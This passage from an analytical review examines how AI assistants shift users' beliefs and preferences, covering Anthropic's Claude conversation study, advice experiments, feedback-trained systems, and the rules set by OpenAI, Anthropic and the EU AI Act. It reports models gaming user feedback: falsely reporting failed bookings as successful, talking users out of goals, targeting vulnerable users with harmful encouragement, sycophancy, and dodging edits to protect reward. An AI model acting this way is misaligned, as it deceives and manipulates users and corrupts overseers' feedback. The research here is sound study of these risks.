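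The rule for beliefs did not require users to express regret. Under it, the classifier found evidence in 0.048% of conversations, about 720, that users had come to believe something false or become more convinced of it. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. The counts for the other two rules might have been higher if those rules had also included users who expressed no regret.

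### Approval and later regret

Claude's users can rate a response with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. The researchers ran their classifiers on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

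The higher approval of flagged conversations does not show that users like being misled. Someone who wants a message written and gets one has good reason to approve, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Flagged conversations became more common during the period, while approval of all conversations rose from about 76% to 84%, so the flagged ones came disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within individual subjects, but they don't report a comparison within months.

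Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. The classifier selected these conversations because the users had expressed regret, so low ratings are close to guaranteed, as the researchers acknowledge. The study also didn't compare one person's ratings before and after sending a message, so it can't show whether people approve at first and change their minds once they see the consequences. The more informative result is that users who had adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average, so approval doesn't rule out a mistake that the user hasn't noticed.

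The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which of several answers people would favour. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit flattery, verdicts or instructions from an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported the distortion. The preference model then chose its top-scoring answer from increasingly large sets. Answers that supported the distortion should have become more common among its choices if it scored them higher than other answers, and rarer if it scored them lower, but their frequency did not change substantially.

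On these prompts, then, the model did not share the tilt in users' ratings, but it did nothing to correct the problem either. The judge was unreliable, however. It sometimes treated identical advice differently only because one answer had added a phrase such as "but you know best". (A later section examines what can happen when a system learns from the approval of people it influences.)

The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

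### Wanted help or lost judgment

A shy person who asks for help with every message to a new partner may be giving up her judgment, or she may have judged correctly that Claude puts her feelings into words better than she does. The transcript would look much the same either way. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that the harm depends on whether it leads a person away from her values. Their classifiers can't determine that from one conversation, because they have no record of what she wanted beforehand or what she thinks a month later.

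The study also has no baseline for what these users would have done without Claude. They might have asked a friend who was just as quick to call the partner a narcissist, or sent a worse message on their own. Someone who had already decided to end a relationship could also ask an assistant for a verdict and a script, in which case the assistant didn't cause the decision. The rates in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often the assistant changed what users wanted.

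Anthropic emphasises that users are not passively manipulated but voluntarily give up their judgment, and that Claude obliges. The transcripts show that people ask for scripts and verdicts, but they can't show why. A person may keep asking for scripts partly because she came to rely on them after using earlier ones.

The paper lists Anthropic as the affiliation of two of its four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, but not of Raymond Douglas or David Duvenaud. A company studying its own product has a reason to find low rates, though this one published findings that reflect badly on it. The choice of judge may matter more, because Claude models filtered, rated and summarised other Claude models' conversations, and a judge trained in a similar way may miss the kinds of flattery they produce. The researchers have published their prompts and guidelines, so other companies could run the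 same analysis on their own assistants with a different judge.

### Experiments that followed people for days or weeks

Experiments can supply the comparison groups and later measurements that the transcripts lack. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice.

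That would be a lot of influence for one conversation if the advice changed what people did, but someone who had already decided to see a doctor could truthfully say she had followed GPT-4o's advice to see one. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because the 59.5% who reported following advice there had received less of it, and it was about hobbies. It is cleaner to compare people by whether the assistant had their personal details. When it did, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not, so the assistant's design probably affected a few people's choices. The advice made no lasting difference to well-being compared with the chats about hobbies.

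In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI kept no information from earlier days, one had access to previous conversations, and one had the user's answers to a long questionnaire. With all three, people became more receptive to the AI's advice over the five days. By the end, they also found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things.

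People who had used either of the first two versions became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those whose AI had their questionnaire answers did not. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so we can't tell how much their comfort would have changed after a week of thinking about relationship problems without one. The difference between versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. The questionnaire group ended up significantly more comfortable asking experts than users of the version without personal information. Personalisation made no difference to how much people regretted what they had shared or decided.

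Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice about conflicts weakened people's intentions to act for the other person's benefit. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Cheng's team also found that chatbots tended to side with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour. These experiments support the concern about Claude's verdicts on absent partners, because they suggest that agreement can change what a person intends to do. In another study that Akbulut and colleagues cite, however, participants seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

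The clearest sign of a changed preference is that people became more willing to confide in an AI after talking to one. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants in two experiments chose whether to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random for a five-minute chat, so many didn't get the one they wanted. Talking to the AI made even those who had asked for a human more willing to choose an AI in future, although participants rated its support as better than a human's only if they had chosen it.

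Shi and colleagues then analysed a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. A shift that builds up over a month of daily use is less likely to be temporary than one measured minutes after a task, though it could still fade once the conversations stop. It could also be a reasonable response to experience, if people had underestimated how well an AI would listen.

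Participants came to prefer an AI for their next personal conversation, but this doesn't show a change in what they wanted from their partners, jobs or landlords. The two could be connected, because a person who takes her next quarrel to an assistant instead of a friend gives the assistant another chance to influence how she handles it. She also has one fewer person to tell her that the message doesn't sound like her.

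## Systems that learn preferences from the users they influence

In nearly all the studies so far, the assistant stayed the same while researchers looked for changes in its users. Commercial assistants change too, because developers train them on what users accept, edit and rate. If an assistant has already influenced those choices, it is learning partly from its own effects on users.

### A log that shows 90% formal

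Suppose a woman wants a formal tone in half of her letters and an informal tone in the rest, but her assistant always proposes a formal draft. She keeps the formal tone whenever she wants it, and also in 80% of the cases where she would have preferred an informal one, because changing it is a nuisance. The share of formal letters in the log is then 50% + 80% × 50% = 90%. An assistant that treats the log as a record of her wishes will infer that she wants a formal tone in 90% of her letters, although her preference has never changed.

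The mistake isn't visible in the log, because a user who really wanted 90% formal letters and corrected every wrong draft would leave the same record. More data wouldn't help, since a thousand letters would only make the 90% estimate more precise. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that infers a user's "revealed preferences" from corrections and other feedback. The method combines many interactions because single reactions are noisy, and it checks that the inferred preference is stable. But a habit of leaving drafts uncorrected can also be stable, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

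To tell the two users apart, the assistant would have to vary what it proposes. If it always proposed informal drafts, and the woman was just as reluctant to change those, 90% of her letters would be informal. The user who corrects every wrong draft would still send formal letters 90% of the time.

The mistake will persist if the assistant always proposes the more common tone, because it will keep proposing formal drafts. If it instead proposed formal drafts only as often as they appear in the log, she would let some unwanted informal drafts stand too, and the formal share would fall from 90% to 82%, then to about 76%, and eventually to 50%.

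Cursor trains its code editor's suggestion feature on what programmers accept and reject. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these values, making a suggestion earns more on average than showing nothing if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the responses for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

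This works well if people reject what they don't want. The letter writer would accept 90% of formal drafts, which earns the assistant an average reward of 0.65, but writing only informal drafts would earn the same. An assistant that guessed the right tone every time would earn only slightly more, 0.75. Programmers have a stronger reason to reject a wrong suggestion, because the code may fail.

Even users' requests can reflect earlier influence. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) presents a formal model in which the first prompt of a conversation depends only on the user, but every later prompt also depends on the model's replies. The first prompt is therefore the cleanest evidence of what the user wanted, though previous conversations may have shaped that too.

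### When the preference follows the log

The woman's preference could also change. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments apparently inferred what they wanted from choices they believed they had made, and she might similarly infer what she wants from the letters she has sent.

Suppose each month her preference moves a tenth of the way towards the share of formal letters she sent. It rises from 50% to 54% in the first month, and after a year she wants a formal tone in about 82% of her letters. The formal share in the log rises only from 90% to 96% in that time, so a developer who watched the log would miss most of the change. The assistant's original estimate of 90% was badly wrong at the start but is much closer by the end, because her preference has moved towards it.

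The monthly rate is invented, and no study has measured one. To measure one, researchers would have to collect letters she writes without a draft in front of her. In the example, about half of these would be formal at the start and about four in five after a year.

### A simulated recommender that shifts its users

In this example, the assistant changes her preference by accident, but training can also reward such changes. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, a system trained to maximise engagement over time can score higher by moving users towards the easier ones, even if nobody designed it to.

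Carroll and colleagues simulated this in 2022, using simulated users and a recommender system, which chooses the videos, articles or products a person sees. At each step, the recommender offers a user a list of items, and the user picks one. The user's preferences, u, and each item, x, are lists of numbers, and their dot product, u·x, is the item's value to the user. Users tend to pick items they value, with some randomness. Their preferences then drift towards ones they expect the recommender to satisfy, though they also hold on to what they already value. The researchers made users more predictable when their preferences fell within either of two regions, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences into those regions.

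A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a model on 7,500 histories of the lists users saw and the choices they made. The model estimates a user's next preferences and is trained to produce estimates that explain the user's next choice. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the model estimates a user's preferences, takes a list from that recommender, simulates a choice, adds it to the history and repeats. Running this with a recommender that picks items at random produces an estimate of how preferences would have changed without the system, which the researchers call natural preference shifts.

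They measure the distance from that path in terms of value:

D = E[ Σₜ (uₜ·xₜ − ũₜ·xₜ) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that point, ũₜ is what those preferences would have been with the random recommender, and E means the average over possible histories. D is large when people like what they see only because the system has changed them. The penalised recommender then maximises

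E[ Σₜ (uₜ·xₜ + ν₁ u₀·xₜ + ν₂ ũₜ·xₜ) ]

where u₀ is the user's initial preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights, both set to 1 in the experiment. In words, an item earns credit for its value to the user as they are now, as they were at the start and as they would have been without the system. Apart from the weights, rewarding the last two values has the same effect as subtracting penalties for distance from the initial preferences and from the natural path.

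Suppose a video about a celebrity feud scores 9 on a user's current preferences, 2 on their initial ones and 1 on those on the natural path, while a gardening video scores 6, 6 and 5. The feud video ranks higher on ordinary engagement, which counts only current preferences (9 to 6), but the gardening video ranks higher on the penalised objective, which adds all three scores (17 to 12).

The table shows results averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. Short-term recommenders considered only the next choice, and long-term ones learned by trial and error to maximise the total.

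| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural-path preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, scoring 7.49, but its choices scored −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would otherwise have had. The difference between these scores, D, was 8.58. Adding the penalty reduced D to 0.71 but also cut engagement to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company would notice it.

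The penalised recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so its higher score confirms only that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether their initial and natural-path preferences deserve the weight the sum gives them.

These results also relied on the users' true preferences, which are known only in a simulation. When the researchers used their learned model instead, they ranked the recommenders correctly but estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's distance from the natural path as 3.53 instead of 8.58. An auditor using such a model might identify the worst system but badly underestimate how far it had shifted users' preferences.

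Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real preferences may change in more complicated ways. Random recommendations also influence people, so even the natural path includes outside influence. For the letter writer, the equivalent would be an assistant that proposed each tone half the time. Her log would be balanced, but it would not show what she would have written without suggestions.

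### Whose preferences should count

After a year with the formal assistant, a woman who used to want formal letters half the time wants them four times out of five. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight possible answers to whether the assistant should serve her earlier or her current preference. A reward function assigns a score to each outcome, and most AI training assumes that a person has just one. In the paper's model, a person's reward function can change, including in response to the AI's actions. The AI influences a person if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

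Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure +100. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's scores will convert him. Before the first exposure, Bob would want the AI never to expose him to conspiracy theories, even if he had become a conspiracy theorist.

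An assistant that serves only a user's original preferences can also harm him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that acts only on his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Acting on initial preferences can also entrench bad habits. A therapy chatbot that learned what a client wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy thoughts might keep encouraging those thoughts when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

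| Objective | Judges actions by | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | what the user wants at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | what the user wants at the end | Allows any influence that the user ends up approving |
| Initial reward | what the user wanted at the start | Locks in early wishes and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | what the user would have wanted without the AI | Rules out improving on the natural path and still makes Derek a poet |
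| Constrained real-time reward | current wishes, with no change to the natural path allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | the immediate response | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still push the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

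Reflective preferences, such as what a person would want without certain biases, fall under privileged reward. They may be the most appealing standard, but someone has to decide which changes count as corrections. The natural shifts objective resembles the team's 2022 proposal, so the later paper is partly a criticism of the earlier one.

Chatbot training comes closest to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. Writers also approve an AI draft after reading it, when the draft may already have changed what they want.

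The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, lets the AI influence someone only if all their possible selves would be at least as well off as if the AI had done nothing. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ, where π is the AI's way of acting, θ is one set of preferences the person could come to have, and EU_θ is the expected total score by those preferences. Among the options that meet this condition, the AI must pick one that it can't improve for one self without making another worse off. Fixing typos might meet the condition, since the woman would want correct spelling whether she liked formal or informal letters. Making every letter formal would not. In Bob's case, only inaction meets it.

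Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem. An AI that considers only one round will leave Bob alone, because converting him starts with a loss. But it will also show people clickbait, which brings an immediate gain and loses their trust later. Planning further ahead lets the AI take that lost trust into account, but also gives it time to benefit from converting Bob.

The formulas alone can't determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also fit situations where the influence seems welcome, such as a child who hates the first piano lesson but loves all the later ones. They doubt that any single objective will work in every setting, but they are cautiously optimistic about building acceptable assistants, because people manage to help one another without having resolved this question.

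### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran regard some influence as unavoidable and propose a limit on it, as one of several constraints on an AI. They compare a user's expected preferences with the system to those under a baseline policy, at each step t:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ] with the system, E[θₜ] under the baseline)

Here θₜ represents the user's preferences and d is a distance measure. The system must keep each Δₜ below a ceiling, δmax, and their sum below a budget, B.

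Suppose a company's assistant may move staff preferences no more than 5 percentage points from the baseline in any month, and no more than 15 points in total. The table shows the percentage of letters in which staff want a formal tone, with the assistant and under two possible baselines.

| Month | With the assistant | Blank page | Formal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 50 | 52 |
| 2 | 56 | 51 | 55 |
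| 3 | 58 | 52 | 57 |
| 4 | 57 | 53 | 57 |

Compared with a blank page, the monthly differences are 3, 5, 6 and 4 points. Their sum, 18, exceeds the total limit, and the third month exceeds the ceiling. Compared with a formal template, the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the assistant passes easily. Its effect on the staff is the same in both comparisons, so whoever chooses the baseline can decide whether the assistant passes.

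Kanwal and Tran leave this choice open because the right comparison depends on the setting. For an educational system, the comparison might be a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing path involves harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Against that baseline, a system could exceed its budget by helping someone stop gambling.

Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. An assistant could open a gap of nearly 5 points overnight without exceeding it. The other limit applies to a total that includes the gap again for every month it lasts, so a steady difference of 1 point would exceed a budget of 15 in the 16th month. A company would need to decide whether to limit how fast preferences shift, how far, or for how long, and write a separate rule for each.

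Measuring θ may be harder still. If the company estimated preferences from the letters staff sent, the preferences of the woman whose log was 90% formal would appear to have shifted by 40 points even though they hadn't changed. The paper contains no experiment, so it offers no evidence that a real system could enforce such a budget.

Another of its constraints requires users to endorse what happened when they look back on it. This constraint has the same weakness as final reward, since people who have changed enough will endorse the change. Combining it with a limit on influence is sensible because the limit doesn't depend on the user's eventual approval.

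### Language models trained on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the users seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

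The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It could not achieve the user's goal, so it earned approval by trying to change that goal. The filter caught fewer of these conversations because a remark about the weather looks harmless.

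In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference after this training. But the users were language models, and the researchers had picked situations where they expected trouble, so the experiments show that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

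Meta has tested similar training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, and then trained chatbots partly to write replies that this model scored highly. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Since only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, that is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

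This chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations, sometimes without reason. The increase in hearts was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers didn't examine whether users came to want anything different.

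OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these effects and says the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, which weakened the main reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that users soon tire of. It would do less against influence that leaves them satisfied, as when Claude users approved of conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

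Cursor's experience suggests that even desirable behaviour can be a way to game feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding assistant that the company updates from user responses as often as every five hours. At one point, the assistant learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. The company noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. A transcript may therefore not show whether a clarifying question protects the user's goal or the assistant's score.

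### Do the users change too?

These systems changed in response to users, but nobody measured whether the users' goals had shifted. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both kinds of change. In 2023, people in 75 countries rated replies from language models and described how they wanted AI to behave. The researchers trained two versions of a Llama model on those ratings, one personalised and the other using everyone's ratings together. In September 2025, 530 of the participants tried both versions without knowing which was which. They also tried the original model and one that had only a written description of the participant.

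People liked both trained versions better than the original, by 4 to 6 points out of 100. The trained versions were also more flattering, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to flattering replies, even after the researchers controlled for length and other traits. These figures suggest that flattery accounts for roughly one point of the trained versions' advantage, and more specific replies for about two. Most of the appeal probably came from improvements people have good reason to want, and a smaller part from flattery.

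Participants' behaviour predicted these ratings poorly. The model they spoke to first or most was the one they said they preferred only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four models. A system that learned only from which models people spoke to would often favour one they did not prefer.

The participants' stated preferences seemed stable. Daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that the description they wrote in 2023 still reflected what they wanted from AI. When offered the chance, 46.8% of the group edited their descriptions, mostly lightly. This is only weak evidence against a large change, because the researchers showed people their old descriptions before asking, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people readily agree with an answer they believe they gave. The descriptions also covered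 how an AI should behave, not what people wanted in the rest of their lives.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 people became more satisfied with an assistant as it adapted to them over several sessions. Their rising satisfaction could mean that the assistant came to fit them or that they got used to it. In the five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues found that changes in how competent and useful people considered the AI came more from repeated use than from personalisation. People's views of an assistant can evidently shift even when it learns nothing about them.

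To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, researchers could randomly give some people an assistant that keeps learning from their responses and others a copy that has stopped learning. Both groups would also do some tasks without help over several months. The loop would be the likely cause if unaided choices shifted further in the first group, while an equal shift in both would mean that learning had made no difference.

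Simulated users are cheaper than real ones, and much of the research in this area relies on them. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users when they held their own conversations, but swapped the top two when they read the real users' conversations. They picked the individual person's favourite only 32% of the time with their own conversations and 40% with the real ones. People's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But an assistant that has to stay close to what one user would have wanted without it needs accurate predictions for that individual, and GPT-4o's predictions for individuals were mostly wrong.

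## Rules and interface designs meant to protect the user's own goals

A developer can tell an assistant to stay close to what a user asked for, even if the assistant can't predict what she would have wanted had she not used it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules of this kind, and the European Union bans some forms of manipulation by AI. Designers have also built writing tools that leave more of the decisions to the writer.

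One ordinary request is enough to compare the rules. A student pastes an essay into an assistant and types "fix the grammar". The essay has many grammatical mistakes, and its argument is weak because the main claim rests on a single anecdote.

### "Fix the grammar" under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the company's models to consider the intent behind a request as well as its literal wording. Under a section called "Avoid overstepping", an assistant asked to transform a text, such as by translating or reformatting it, should change only what the user asked it to change, though in a conversation it may say that other changes are warranted.

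OpenAI's example is a short program that should find the smallest number in a list but returns zero when all the numbers are positive. The user asks only for type annotations. In the approved answer, the assistant adds them and points out the bug below the code without fixing it. The student's assistant should likewise correct the verbs and commas, leave the argument as it is and add a note that one anecdote is weak support. GPT-5 mini broke this rule when it softened a sceptic's verdict on self-driving cars during a grammar edit, unless the instructor's comments counted as a request for the change.

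The student won't always get the note. OpenAI tells the model to make the correction without comment when a developer wants only the corrected text, as with a "fix grammar" button in an email program.

When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI also lets its models assume that users weakly prefer kindness and truth. This assumption must never override an instruction, so the tenant who asked for a blunt complaint should get one.

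The rules let the assistant intervene more when a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals. In one example, a user says they are quitting tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved answer, the assistant reminds the user that they wanted a stable income and a new home, and suggests alternatives without providing the letter. OpenAI marks an answer that simply provides the letter as a violation. It says the aim is never to persuade, and the assistant should respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. But an assistant that holds back the letter puts an earlier wish ahead of the current one, and could easily cause a choice shift. Carroll and colleagues' objection applies here, since someone has to decide which of a person's preferences counts.

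These examples come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI summarises updates from December 2025 and August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes*, and neither summary mentions a change to the rules on intent or overstepping.

### Instructions the user can't see

The rule against overstepping is a default, which a developer building a product on OpenAI's models can override with an explicit instruction. The developer's instructions also outrank the user's. For example, a developer could tell the model to make the text warmer whenever a user asks for a grammar check. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such instructions and may have different goals from the developer. By default, the assistant should be open about anything a user might find surprising, but a developer can override that rule too.

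The same applies to opinions. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis. Yet it approves of an example in which a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Jakesch and colleagues gave their autocomplete its opinion in much the same way, and it shifted what people thought. OpenAI might still ban a covertly partisan writing tool, because it prohibits using its models for manipulation and warns that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies.

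OpenAI deliberately designs its models to defer to instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the models obeyed only the instructions they considered good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That worry is reasonable, but deferring to instructions leaves the user's protection partly to whoever built the product. A rule against having an agenda also does little about a slant that nobody chose, such as GPT-4o's tendency to suggest Christmas.

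### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment and less on worked examples. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to the goals and standards behind them, and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Correcting the student's verbs but leaving a missing full stop, because punctuation isn't grammar, would be too literal, while replacing the anecdote with statistics would be too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which supports telling the student about the weak argument. The two companies' rules therefore lead to the same answer on this request.

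Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something is wrong. This is a sensible check on deliberate influence, but Claude can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed. Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, but a user whose wishes have already changed may easily pass this or any other test based on endorsement.

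Written rules don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect its rules, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude. Karpo and Chernodub's results with newer models from both companies are consistent with this. When the models were told only to fix errors, many of their changes matched no human correction.

OpenAI uses 596 prompts to test whether its models follow 225 points in the rules, or between two and three per point on average. A test of that size can reveal a rule that models ignore, but OpenAI would need hundreds of essays for a single rule to learn how often a model asked to "fix the grammar" changes an essay's conclusion.

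### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
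- Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban the same month. Under them, a company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or human feedback. Something like Williams and colleagues' simulated booking assistant, which learned to talk users out of their trips, might therefore meet the first condition if a company released it, but a cancelled holiday would hardly count as significant harm. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects a person's autonomy.

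Ordinary help can change what people write or think without coming close to meeting these conditions. Suppose the assistant softens the student's conclusion and she hands the essay in. She has submitted something she would not have written, but the assistant used no recognisable manipulative technique, she could have read the text first, and nobody suffered significant harm. Even if she comes to believe the softer conclusion, the ban doesn't cover a change of mind that leads to no harmful decision.

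The opinionated autocomplete comes closer, because its suggestions covertly favoured one side and most writers didn't notice. But the Act is mainly concerned with serious damage to people's health or finances, not a half-point shift in opinion about standardised tests. The Act also covers harm to groups, and the guidelines allow for harm that builds up over time, so a company couldn't defend a slant repeated across millions of texts just because each shift was small. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, and the experiments on writing assistants didn't measure any.

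Such a high threshold makes sense because a law that banned all unintended influence would apply to spell checkers and to any software that gives students feedback.

Article 50(2) of the Act does distinguish between correcting a text and changing its meaning. It requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, but exempts standard editing and systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A grammar checker that rewrites conclusions might lose this exemption. The mark would help others recognise AI text, but it wouldn't show the student which of her sentences had changed.

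The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law against practices such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law doesn't yet impose any duties on assistants. Consumer law usually doesn't require significant harm, which could make the new act easier to apply than the existing ban. But consumer law mostly protects people's decisions as buyers, so the act may not cover help that involves no sale, such as a grammar edit.

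### Asking before guessing

The designs below try to prevent unwanted changes as they happen. They matter more because explaining the risk to users has not worked reliably so far, whether through warnings about biased autocomplete or disclaimers about exaggerated drafts.

When an assistant asks a clarifying question, the user can supply information that the assistant would otherwise have to guess. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the time a question would take the user. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for the city in New York and mention that other cities share the name. If someone wants a Valentine's card for her husband, it should first ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card wouldn't be much use to her.

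Asking users questions mainly helps with misreadings of what they want, and M R and colleagues measured a benefit for that purpose. But their participants had a reference image to match, so the experiment couldn't show whether questions protect a goal that might change.

A question can also influence the answer. OpenAI's example for the Valentine's card lists "sweet and romantic, funny, or a mix of both" as options. A woman who wanted to write something wistful may pick one of these because they are listed. The assistant would then have caused a choice shift even though it understood her answer correctly. Open questions avoid this, but are harder for people who need examples first, like Saracay and colleagues' shoppers. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly give people an open question or a list of options, then compare what they choose later when given neither.

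### Approving every change

If an assistant shows each change and waits for approval, the student can reject "in the near term" before it reaches her teacher. This addresses output shifts directly. It might also prevent some attitude shifts, since someone who knows the assistant wrote a sentence has less reason to infer her own opinion from it.

No experiment described so far compared the same edits with and without visible marking, so the size of either benefit is unknown. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging, because people who used the opinionated autocomplete approved each addition, and their posts and opinions still shifted.

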